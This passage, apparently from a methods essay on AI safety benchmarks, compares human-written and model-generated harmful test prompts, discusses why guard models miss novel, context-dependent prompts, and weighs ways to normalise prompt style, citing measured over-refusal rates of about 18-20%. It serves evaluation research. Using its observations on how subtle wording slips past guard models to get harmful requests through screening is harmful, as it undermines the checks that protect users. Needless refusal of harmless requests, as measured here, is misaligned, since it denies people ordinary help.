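Models wrote both the generic and the grounded synthetic prompts, but the generic ones led to fewer failures than the human-written prompts and the grounded ones led to more. How a team instructs its generator may therefore matter more than whether a person or a model writes the prompts. Rashid and colleagues found that the generic prompts were less nuanced and implicit than the other two sets, and suggest that this may explain part of the difference. They didn't test this by changing only the wording, and the sets also differ in topic and detail.

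Prompts with similar failure rates can still differ. One guard model (a model that screens text for harm) rated 14% of the human-written prompts as safe, compared with 56% of the most detailed grounded ones. The grounded prompts may be subtler, as Rashid and colleagues believe, or some may be less harmful. Either way, a team that used them to fill gaps in the human-written set would add a noticeably different kind of prompt.

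The human-written prompts in this study come from benchmarks, so the results don't show how synthetic prompts compare with those of real users. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* comes closer by comparing 184 harmful posts from the forum 4chan with versions rewritten by a model. It found no significant difference in how models handled the two. This is mildly reassuring about paraphrasing, but the rewritten posts kept the original content, whereas a model filling a sparse category has to invent it. The posts were also material for tasks such as translation, not requests for help.

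New prompts may also be harder to recognize as harmful than familiar ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 written for the study, and every model did worse on the new ones. The paper attributes this to wording, since the public prompts are explicit and the new ones depend more on context. Another possible reason is that some guard models had seen the public prompts in training.

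A team that filters candidates with a guard model may therefore lose more of the subtle ones. The team could detect this by comparing the candidates' style before and after filtering.

*Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of research on harmful content, concludes that automated methods now exceed human writers in success rate and diversity. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the loss of variety over 12 rounds described above, because a generator could start out more varied than a human team and then narrow as it learns what works. But neither result shows that synthetic prompts resemble human ones. Gill and colleagues also warn that making generated test items harder can make them sound artificial, so a team may have to give up some realism to match the difficulty of its sources.

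### Rewriting every prompt in one style

The simplest remedy is to put all the prompts in the same form. Xie and colleagues did this for SORRY-Bench by asking their collectors to phrase every prompt as a command. If everyone follows the rule, sentence form can't explain a difference in results between two harm categories.

The rule covers only one aspect of style, so two commands can still differ in length, vocabulary and tone. A stricter rule could cover these too, but it would make the benchmark narrower. Results for short, plain commands may not predict well how a model responds to slang or to a specialist's question. Xie and colleagues test other styles separately, so they can measure the effect of wording without mixing it into the main score.

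Rewriting a prompt can also change its difficulty. For Mistral 7B, turning a set of questions into commands might raise compliance by about 13 points, if the effect works equally in both directions. Replacing technical terms with plain words would probably lower compliance. Results for a rewritten prompt may therefore not be comparable with published results for the original. Rewriting may also affect some harm categories more than others, since a rule against jargon changes prompts about chemistry more than prompts about insults.

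If a model is used for rewriting, it should rewrite both the sourced and the added prompts. Rewriting only the added ones would leave the model's style in just one group. The team should also check that each rewritten prompt still makes the same request, and keep the originals to test both versions on a few models.

Another approach is to leave the sourced prompts alone and write the added ones to match. *The Safety Operator* (2026) expanded JailbreakBench's 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests this way. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 200 more pairs under instructions to use 12 to 14 words and direct commands. The paper also calibrated the new harmless prompts so that models wrongly refused about 18% to 20% of them, in line with the original benchmark. Results on the original prompts stay comparable with earlier ones, but 12 to 14 words is a very narrow range, and the added prompts copy whatever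 is artificial about the originals.

For a larger benchmark, it seems better to give every category the same mix of styles. A team might make 60% of the prompts in each category commands and 40% questions, with similar proportions of short and long prompts. This removes the average difference in style between categories but keeps the variety. It requires more planning, and the team should assign styles to requests at random so that the mildest requests don't all become questions.

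If the sourced and added prompts in a finished dataset differ in style, a team can control for sentence form and length when it compares their difficulty statistically. If every sourced prompt is a command and every added one is a question, the team first has to rewrite a sample of each in the other form to separate the effect of phrasing from the effect of source.
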